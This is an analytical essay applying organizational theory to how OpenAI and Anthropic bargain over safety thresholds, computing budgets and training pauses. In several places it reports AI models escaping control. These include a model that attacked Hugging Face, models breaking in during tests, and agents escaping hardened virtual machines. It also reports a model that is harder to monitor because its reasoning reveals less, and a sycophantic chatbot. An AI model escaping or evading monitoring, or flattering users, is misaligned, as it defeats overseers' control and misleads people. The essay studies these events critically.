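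The problem of late review also applies to AI developers. Integrity researchers proposed weakening downstream MSI after it had become part of the News Feed, so any fix would show up as lost engagement. If they had reviewed the formula before launch, the same choice would have looked like forgoing a gain. OpenAI faced a similar problem when it decided how far to roll back the April update.

Both companies also reorganized safety teams and said the work would continue elsewhere. Facebook dispersed Civic Integrity a month after the election, and OpenAI moved the Preparedness team's work to other groups in 2026, though it denies disbanding the team. Neither move proves that safety lost influence. Staff who join a product team may catch problems earlier, but they may also report to a manager judged mainly on growth.

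Release thresholds have no close equivalent in the Facebook record. Facebook adjusted its ranking constantly, while a company can hold back the launch of a frontier model. OpenAI's "High" threshold is supposed to protect the public from a harmful launch, whereas Zuckerberg's condition kept safety fixes from reducing engagement. A published threshold also gives safety staff something to cite before anyone knows what a delay will cost. However, these thresholds cover severe risks such as biological weapons and would not have stopped a chatbot that flattered its users. The comparison with Facebook is therefore strongest for everyday harm to chatbot users.

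The comparison between social media and AI companies is weakest for catastrophic risks. Facebook's researchers could count angry reactions, survey users and repeat an experiment the following month. Courts could penalize Meta years later because the harm had happened to many people and left evidence. A disaster that has never occurred can't be measured in these ways, and a fine afterwards might come too late to matter. The commercial pressure also differs, because arguments and compulsive scrolling brought Facebook much of the attention it sold, whereas few of an AI company's customers want help with a biological weapon. For the company, the drawbacks of safeguards against that risk are mainly delays and false positives.

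AI safety researchers also help to build the product, because alignment work is part of what makes a model worth paying for. This overlap between safety and product work can reduce conflict, but it also gives safety researchers a stake in the launch they are supposed to judge. Facebook's integrity teams, by contrast, mostly removed or demoted material that people were already engaging with. But at least one person at Facebook, Quiñonero, had a similar stake, having helped to build the company's targeting and ranking systems before he led the team that studied their effects. When Hao asked him whether algorithms had played any part in spreading lies and hate speech, he answered, "Honest to God. I don't know."

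## Safety commitments as bargains between groups

Unlike Facebook's integrity staff, a safety group at an AI company may have a release threshold to cite. Cyert and March's work helps explain why groups that disagree about safety may still accept such a threshold, and why that agreement becomes harder to maintain as models approach it.

### How a coalition agrees on a policy

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Cyert and March treated the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, investors and customers who want different things from it. The members bargain over the firm's goals, and they stay as long as the result is good enough for them.

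Members win each other's support with side payments, which can be money but are often promises about policy. A safety researcher who could earn a high salary at several companies may care more about how each one releases its models, so a promise to hold back dangerous models can be more effective than a bonus in recruiting that person. Consistent with this, Hao describes people who joined OpenAI trusting the nonprofit to stop the commercial side. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for research on controlling superhuman AI may also have been a side payment.

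A promise to hold back a model binds everyone in the company, unlike a researcher's bonus, which doesn't affect the product group's plans. A company can easily promise conflicting things, such as fast releases to investors and thorough testing to staff. Cyert and March thought vague goals let such promises coexist, at least until a decision forces the company to choose between them.

*Bringing Politics Back In* (Levinthal and Pham, 2024) draws on March's later work to explain which demands succeed. A group has an advantage when it wants something close to what the others want. Groups can also join forces if neither minds what the other is asking for. Such indifference may explain why safety thresholds were easy to agree on in 2023, when models were still far from the most dangerous levels. A product manager gave up little by promising to stop at a point the company might not reach for years,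 and a safety researcher gained a written rule. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its internal discussions, so this is an inference.

Groups that renegotiated everything each month would get little work done. Cyert and March argued that budgets and precedent keep old bargains in place. A budget for the extra computing that OpenAI's safety monitoring requires could do this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts that computing at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Once planners include that amount, the safety group no longer has to ask for it, and anyone who wants to use the chips for something else has to argue for the change.

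OpenAI has also appealed to precedent. In June 2025, it prepared extra safeguards as its models approached the "High" level in biology. Fourteen months later, the company referred to those steps in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and wrote that it was "applying the same principle" to cyberattacks.

### Setting a minimum instead of weighing goals

A stable bargain can leave the underlying goals in conflict. Cyert and March's quasi-resolution of conflict includes local rationality and the acceptable-level rule, under which a goal must reach a set minimum and then stops influencing the decision. The firms they described had separate goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Managers looked for a plan that met all five minimums rather than the best possible mix.

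Suppose 4% of attacks on a new model succeed today. One week of work would cut this to 2%, and two weeks would cut it to 1%. Executives could put a dollar value on each percentage point and weigh it against lost revenue, or they could set a rule that no more than 2% of attacks may succeed.

| Weekly revenue from launching | Value of removing one percentage point | Delay if executives weigh the goals | Delay under the 2% rule |
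|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $6 million | One week | One week |
| $15 million | $6 million | None | One week |
| $10 million | $11 million | Two weeks | One week |

When the launch becomes more valuable, executives who weigh the goals against each other stop waiting, but the rule still delays the launch. The safety group doesn't have to win the same argument again each time revenue rises. In return, it can no longer demand more than the minimum. In the last row, a second week would cost $10 million and remove a point worth $11 million, but the model has already passed, so nobody has to wait.

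Under the rule, the groups also don't have to agree on a dollar value. People who can't agree whether a percentage point is worth $6 million or $11 million might still accept a 2% limit. They do have to agree on the limit, though, since a 4% limit would require no delay and a 1% limit would require a two-week delay.

Someone who can't change the limit may still get the result they want by choosing the size of the test or the number of retries. A model with a true rate of 3% should fail, but if the testers make only 100 attempts, there is a 42% chance that two or fewer succeed and the model passes. If the product group can ask for retests, the chance of at least one pass in three tries is about 80%. A single test with 1,000 attempts would reduce the chance of passing to about 3%.

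### How OpenAI's thresholds changed

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework "a living document". The framework rated models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower.

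OpenAI replaced this text in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no part in its actual work. It also stopped judging safeguards by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards in place, an approach it called flawed, and began assessing each safeguard separately.

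*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, welcomed the framework's clearer structure and its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But the critique also pointed out that the new text didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment". In Cyert and March's terms, OpenAI had named the goal without setting the acceptable level.

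The revision also changed which risks the thresholds cover. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion because it didn't fit the criteria and, in the company's view, often needs a society-wide response. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for such a response doesn't excuse OpenAI from acting too.

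Nine days after the revision, OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The old persuasion category covered models that could persuade people to act on new beliefs, so it probably wouldn't have applied to a model that agreed with people too readily.

Under a new clause, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk to everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

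These conditions rule out the simplest race to the bottom, since two companies can't each be more protective than the other, but they still allow the least careful company to influence everyone else's minimum. A safety researcher at OpenAI who cites the threshold in an argument may find that a competitor's actions have changed it.

The text was strictest about "Critical" models. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, although this instruction appeared in a column of "guidelines". OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

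This was tested in August 2026, while OpenAI was developing a model called Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, and it paused any work on the model that didn't meet tighter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, for two weeks. It said that its largest planned run was still on hold and that it would revise the framework.

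The large run resumed on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise. It had specified stricter safeguards by the time it gave Astra the rating, and it said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A critic could answer that development slowed but didn't stop. They could add that OpenAI wrote the new standards itself, decided it had met them and released the model, all in less than four weeks. On 28 September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its training practices. The 2025 text is compatible with both positions, because it doesn't specify where OpenAI must set out a Critical standard or who outside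 the company must accept it.

The test results left similar room for judgement. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get banned help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't announce what percentage would have been too low. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added that Astra was better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor, because it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. To apply the threshold, someone had to decide whether better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring, which is the kind of trade-off the threshold was supposed to replace.

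### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied dangerous abilities to numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined.

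Anthropic (2026) has since explained that it wanted the policy to act as "an internal forcing function". It wanted to show its growing staff that safeguards mattered by making them a requirement for launching models. Anthropic believes this worked. Staff developed better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests about biology and chemistry to meet the level 3 standard, and the company put that level's safeguards into effect in May 2025. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but it fits the idea that a minimum standard saves a safety group from arguing its case at every launch.

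Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons, one of which was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

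Anthropic also pointed to the lack of government action and to safeguards that no company could build alone. The research institute RAND had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made the higher levels easy to meet by defining them differently, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

The new text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July version says of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reported that Anthropic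 had cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Both companies' policies now depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI may lower its standard if a rival is careless, while Anthropic promises to do more than its own plan if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but had never said that it depended on other companies adopting similar ones. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document.

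The critics have the stronger argument about what people could reasonably expect. Employees could know that Anthropic had the right to revise the policy without realizing that it might drop the central promise when keeping it became a burden. Anthropic changed the text before reaching the higher levels, which was more honest than reaching them and ignoring it, but that was also when the promise was about to matter most. If leaders can rewrite a minimum as a model approaches it, the safety group loses the protection listed in the second row of the table.

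In place of some hard commitments, Anthropic now publishes goals and grades its own progress. For example, in February it aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that staff finished on 6 October 2026. Goals like this can be more ambitious than thresholds because missing one doesn't stop a launch, which also means a safety researcher can't use them to stop one.

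Anthropic still uses capability thresholds and still changes them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. By July, a model met the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Extra staff or chips could speed up progress too, so somebody has to judge how much of the speedup came from automation. The researchers whose work would face new restrictions are probably best placed to do so.

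A company can also delay a model without a rule requiring it to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers being "willing (or required)" to delay it if they see signs of trouble. Without a written requirement to point to, safety staff have to persuade the company's leaders to delay.

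### Telling a compromise from decoupling

Critics often suspect that safety policies are for show, which John Meyer and Brian Rowan's theory of decoupling could explain. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organizations adopt formal policies partly because outsiders expect them, then keep daily work separate so that the policies don't interfere with it.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described two kinds of gap. The first is between policy and practice, as when a company promises to test every model but skips the tests. The second is between practice and the intended result, as when a company runs every promised test but the tests do little to prevent harm. Outsiders can more easily overlook the second because the paperwork is in order.

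An honest compromise may produce a weak policy, such as a 4% limit, but people know what the groups agreed and the company always enforces it. If the company instead sets a 1% limit and routinely ignores it, that is decoupling. Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. For example, Facebook kept recommending political groups for months after it had promised Congress to stop, and miscommunication seems to have been part of the cause.

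By this standard, version 3 of Anthropic's policy isn't a case of decoupling between policy and practice, because Anthropic openly lowered its promise. Anthropic also openly describes a gap between practice and result, by publishing its own plans beside the stronger measures it believes the industry needs. Readers may still reasonably object to those plans.

OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Because it extended the coverage within weeks, the omission looks more like a mistake than a lasting gap. But it exposes a weakness in any safeguard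 that depends on a model's measured ability, because staff who underestimate the model won't turn the safeguard on.

The delays to Astra are evidence that OpenAI's framework wasn't only for show. A company that only wanted a respectable document would have had little reason to delay valuable training runs. But the Hugging Face incident weakens this evidence because it happened at about the same time, and executives might have ordered many of the same delays in response even without a framework.

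### Scoring companies against their promises

Individual cases don't show how often companies keep their commitments. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues attempted a broader test in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Sixteen companies had signed up to eight commitments, such as testing models and protecting their weights, which the White House first announced in 2023. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

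OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means that outsiders had no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have protected its weights, since security staff have good reasons to keep their methods private. OpenAI's high score is also limited evidence, because a company can disclose a great deal and still make poor decisions.

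Another assessment, by Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), scored the quality of twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

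Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally hadn't quantified how much risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. Both are parts of an acceptable-level rule, and without them a company can comply with its framework and still decide each difficult case as it likes. The scores measure what the companies wrote, so a firm with a vague framework and careful staff would get low scores. They also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy and the events around Astra.

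### When bargaining helps a company change

Bargaining can weaken a safety commitment, but it can also help a company respond to new conditions. Levinthal and Pham studied this with a computer simulation of a company whose subunits serve different markets. The company chooses an overall strategy, and each subunit adapts its policies to it. A subunit's power depends on how much it contributes to profit. Levinthal and Pham compared a company where the dominant coalition chooses the strategy for its own benefit with one where a leader with limited knowledge tries to do what is best for everyone.

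When conflict between the subunits' goals was low or moderate, the selfish coalition adapted faster. In an invented example of how this can happen, a company's consumer and business divisions earn $60 million and $40 million a year under a strategy that favours consumers. The market then shifts, and they earn $45 million and $50 million. If the company changed strategy immediately, they would earn $25 million and $65 million, because both have adapted their work to the old strategy.

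The well-meaning leader keeps the current strategy because it yields a total profit of $95 million, compared with $90 million under a new one. But the business division now earns more than half the profit, so it has the most power, and it forces the change because it would gain from the new strategy. If both divisions then adapt and the total rises to $110 million, the company ends up better off.

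Strong conflict reverses the result. Suppose the shift to the consumer strategy leaves the business division earning only $20 million, against the consumer division's $45 million. The business division is then too weak to force a change, even if a new strategy would eventually raise the total to $110 million. The consumer division sticks with the strategy that keeps it in charge, an outcome Levinthal and Pham call entrenchment.

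Some evidence from real organizations supports the link between money and power. Levinthal and Pham cite a 1974 study in which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik found that the best predictor of a university department's power was its share of outside grants and contracts. Powerful departments then got larger shares of the university's own budget.

A safety group brings in little revenue directly, so by this measure it would rarely lead a coalition. Its position can improve when an accident or a lawsuit makes its work valuable to the groups that earn money. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave more computing power to safety and delayed some of its most important training. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman explained that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. This response could have come from a shift of power between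 groups or from a decision by Altman alone.

The simulation fits AI companies only loosely, because its subunits are businesses that each serve a market, while a safety group and a product group work on the same model. It also omits the power alignment researchers have because their skills are rare and they can leave for a competitor. If the simulation's main result carries over, a fixed threshold is most useful to a safety group in a company with severe conflict, where the group can expect little from further bargaining. The dominant groups in such a company also have the strongest reason to rewrite the threshold.

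## Attending to one goal at a time, and the role of slack

A release threshold sets in advance how safe a model must be, but groups also argue over which work comes first and who gets the chips. Cyert and March described two ways a firm can live with such conflicts without resolving them. It can pursue conflicting goals one after another, which they called sequential attention. Or it can keep enough slack (spare money, time, staff or computing power) that its groups seldom compete for the same resources.

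### Taking turns

Cyert and March give the example of a firm that wants steady production and satisfied customers, but its customers keep changing their orders. Managers rush orders through when customers complain, then return to a steady schedule when the rush jobs disrupt the factory. Nobody works out the right balance, and the conflict may go unnoticed because managers seldom consider both goals at the same meeting.

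Which goal a company attends to depends on which problem is most urgent. Cyert and March thought managers look for new solutions mainly when something has gone wrong. In an AI company, an incident makes safety urgent, while a launch date or a competitor's announcement makes the product urgent. Safety work should therefore gain staff, chips and executives' time after an incident and lose them as a deadline approaches. ChatGPT's history in 2025 roughly follows this pattern. OpenAI promised new tests after the sycophantic update in April and released a safer model in August, then set a target for more daily users in October.

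Extra safety work after an incident can also be reasonable, because the incident is evidence that the risk was higher than people thought. Executives who have learned this should keep the new safeguards until fresh evidence shows that the risk has fallen. If they were only giving safety its turn, the safeguards will weaken at the next deadline even though nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

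Attending to one goal at a time works best when a firm can soon correct the problems caused by neglecting the others. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot within days, but no company can take back stolen model weights.

### How spare chips hide a disagreement

Cyert and March defined slack as whatever a firm has beyond the minimum needed to keep every member of its coalition from leaving. In good times the members get more than this minimum, which gives the firm something to cut in bad times and also postpones arguments.

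| Units of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research group wants | 50 | 50 |
| Product group wants | 25 | 50 |
| Safety group wants | 15 | 15 |
| Total wanted | 90 | 115 |
| Available | 100 | 100 |

Nobody's goals have changed. Before the growth, executives could say that safety came first without taking chips from anyone else. Afterwards, the company is 15 units short, which is exactly what the safety group uses. A generous safety budget is therefore weak evidence of a company's priorities when it has plenty to spend, and its cuts during a shortage are much better evidence.

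One kind of slack can't always replace another. A company with billions in the bank can still be very short of time, because it can't buy an extra week before a competitor's event and new data centres take a long time to build.

### Why struggling airlines sold more aircraft

If slack protects safety, we would expect companies short of money to neglect safety. This is the common view, and Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found evidence for it in the records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's profit margin with its accidents the following year, so that the cost of a crash couldn't explain the low profit. Lower margins were associated with more accidents and hazardous near misses, especially at smaller airlines. Rose counted fatal and non-fatal accidents together because the average airline had a fatal accident only about once every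 six years.

In *Safe or Profitable?* (2019), Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied how airlines respond to accidents. They combined accident records for airlines worldwide with data on the aircraft each airline owned, bought and sold, as they explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. They counted only hull losses, accidents that leave an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. An airline can respond by selling models that seem less safe, but this is expensive because it may have to sell at a discount and buy replacements at a premium.

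Among airlines with above-average safety records, the less profitable ones increased their aircraft sales by 55% after a hull loss, compared with 29% for the more profitable ones. Among airlines with below-average safety records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell. Unfavourable press coverage of a model also made less profitable airlines more inclined to sell, but had less effect than accidents.

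Gaba and Greve's explanation is that managers whose airline is missing its goals start to worry that it will fail, so they give priority to whichever goal seems more important to its survival. A weak airline might not survive the scandal of another crash, though a profitable one could. Financial pressure can therefore draw senior managers' attention towards safety, contrary to the common view.

The less profitable airlines weren't safer overall. Greve says in INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* that senior executives decide on aircraft sales and know what an accident could do to the company. Managers further down may respond to low profits with savings that slightly reduce safety, and the executives may replace aircraft partly to compensate. This would reconcile the study with Rose's and is a good example of local rationality. The sales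 could also have other explanations, such as a weak airline needing cash after an accident. And a sale does little for passenger safety overall if another airline keeps flying the aircraft.

Peter Madsen found a different pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, where Madsen taught, accidents were most likely when an airline was closest to its financial target. For every 10% that its results differed from the target in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. Madsen suspected that people take more risks to reach a goal, often without realizing it. Many of the 915 accidents were minor. But if the explanation is right, a company about to hit a target may be more tempted to cut corners than one far short of it. An AI company in the last weeks before a launch is in a similar position.

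The survival explanation is harder to apply to AI companies. A plane crash is sudden, public and easy to trace to an airline, whereas much of the harm from AI is slow or hard to trace. An airline can also reduce its risk by buying aircraft with a better record, but an AI developer can't buy models with decades of safe use behind them. Most importantly, executives at a struggling AI company may see a competitor's better model as the main threat to its survival, in which case low profits would push them towards faster releases. The airline pattern seems more likely where harm has already become expensive, as it had when OpenAI shelved its erotic chatbot while facing lawsuits over users' deaths.

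### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the date in advance and that safety staff felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks. Before the testing began, the company had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. A member of the Preparedness team said the tests had taken a single week, which was tight but long enough to complete them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

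This is what sequential attention predicts before a deadline. OpenAI still ran the tests, but only in the time left before the launch date. Google's conference probably explains why the date was hard to move, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI shortened the safety tests rather than, for example, launching with fewer features.

A schedule with no slack is risky even if every test fits into it. Suppose a model needs five sets of tests, and each has a 10% chance of a problem that takes several more days to fix. The chance that all five go smoothly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the other 41% of cases, the testers have to skip a check or ask to delay a launch that colleagues already expect.

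The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that the staff hadn't had time to double-check their work, and that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion. OpenAI's system card, published in August, rated persuasion "medium", which allowed release. If OpenAI's rating is correct, the hurried tests led to the right decision, but the public had to wait almost three months for the evidence.

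### The fifth of its computing power that OpenAI promised

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned the week GPT-4o launched. OpenAI had set up the team under them in July 2023 to find a way, within four years, to control AI systems much more capable than people. The pledge of computing power was for this team. After the resignations, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other research groups.

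Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied publicly that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Later that month, Fortune reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its share had never come close to 20%. Fortune relied on anonymous sources, and Leike had just resigned, but their accounts agree.

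The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose the company had 100 units in the first year and its supply then doubled annually, giving it 1,500 units over four years. If the pledge meant 20 units every year, the team would get 80 units, or about 5% of the total. If it meant 20 units spread over the four years, the team would get little more than 1%. On either reading, the pledge would take the largest share of supply in the first year. At 20 units a year, that share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team after about ten months, before growth in supply would have made the pledge easy to keep.

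Chips were also scarce in those months. In November 2023, so many people wanted ChatGPT that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new paying subscribers. Keeping a promise that had looked feasible in July now meant using chips that customers also needed, much as in the table above. But Sutskever also voted to dismiss Altman that November, and his team may have lost influence when Altman returned. Scarcity is the better explanation if the refusals began before the dismissal, and the boardroom fight is if they began only afterwards. Both may have contributed, since a team's requests are easier to refuse when chips are short and it has lost its backer.

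### Asking for chips or asking for time

Some safety researchers think a safety team should ask for computing power rather than delays. They argue that capability staff, who make models more powerful, will grumble about losing 5% of their chips but will fight a safety review that delays a release.

The difference makes sense if much of the research consists of separate experiments. Suppose the capability staff have planned 100 experiments, worth 100 points, 99 points and so on down to 1, for a total of 5,050. Giving up 5% of the chips means dropping the five least promising experiments, which are worth 15 points, or 0.3% of the total, but a delay holds up the best results along with the worst. Giving up 20% of the chips means losing 210 points, or 4.2%. Four times the chips therefore means 14 times the loss, so researchers who would accept a 5% share might well resist OpenAI's 20% pledge.

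This assumes that managers can tell which experiments are least promising. It also doesn't apply to a single large training run, where losing 5% of the chips would stretch 100 days to about 105. But 5% of a leading developer's chips would still give safety research a huge amount of computing power. A team could use it to recruit excellent people and do years of useful work without delaying a launch, and both sides might consider that a good trade.

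Critics reply that this produces safety work that never slows development. A company can spend a small share of its resources on a safety team, get good publicity and develop its models as it would have anyway. In their view, Superalignment shows what happens when a team claims enough computing power to affect the schedule.

The reply goes too far, because research can make a model safer without delaying it. A better monitoring tool, for example, can be ready in time for the next model. But the critics are right to ask about bad results. If nobody will move a launch date, a safety team that finds a danger can only report it. Safety work can sometimes stop a release, though. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after disappointing alignment tests.

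### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also gave up training time. Immediately after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the work case by case, restarting some of it and rebuilding the rest. The August pauses in reinforcement learning followed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

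The timing fits sequential attention, but OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Astra's possible Critical rating was also a reason to pause, so outsiders can't tell how much the incident contributed.

As OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments, it temporarily gave priority to safety and alignment work. It also set up a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses a great deal of computing power and also gives staff a reason to stop a run, so a safety measure can take both computing power and time.

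The pause had less effect on the nearest deadline. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) notes that Altman still expected to launch new models soon and said the pause would affect later releases. Astra went on sale on 3 September, sixteen days after OpenAI announced the pause. The time for safety work seems to have come mostly from the part of the schedule furthest from a launch.

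OpenAI was also under financial pressure. Its revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. According to 刘, some investors were disappointed that it wasn't catching up with Anthropic. So a company with disappointing results became more careful after an incident, as the airlines Gaba and Greve studied did. This is only one case, though, and a loss that investors are willing to fund is less dangerous than the same loss at an airline. Some online critics also suspected that safety might be an excuse for training runs that had gone badly.

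The new safeguards lasted at least into the autumn. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing, and how the company had used its strongest models to attack them. The attacking agents had found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Frontier training was resuming by then, so this looks more like learning than a temporary shift of attention to safety. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

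### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay that November fits sequential attention less well. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The run would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to give staff time to improve alignment and the security of the weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident or suspected incident had led to the decision. Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its models during tests that July, so earlier incidents may have influenced its leaders.

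Slack is a better explanation. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that eleven days before announcing the delay, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the news. Other events may have moved the price, but investors clearly didn't panic. The company could also spare staff. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to alignment and related projects.

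Time was scarcer than money. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This faster pace may have given the company some time to spare, but it was also a reason to be more careful.

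Readers of StanislavKrym's post on LessWrong disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. One asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the chips for later stages of training anyway. Another said that transferring researchers was a real sacrifice.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of the postponed run using a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimate was that the postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic delayed one run but continued its research, so its staff's discoveries in the meantime can still go into the January model.

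Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it could grow longer. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

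| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

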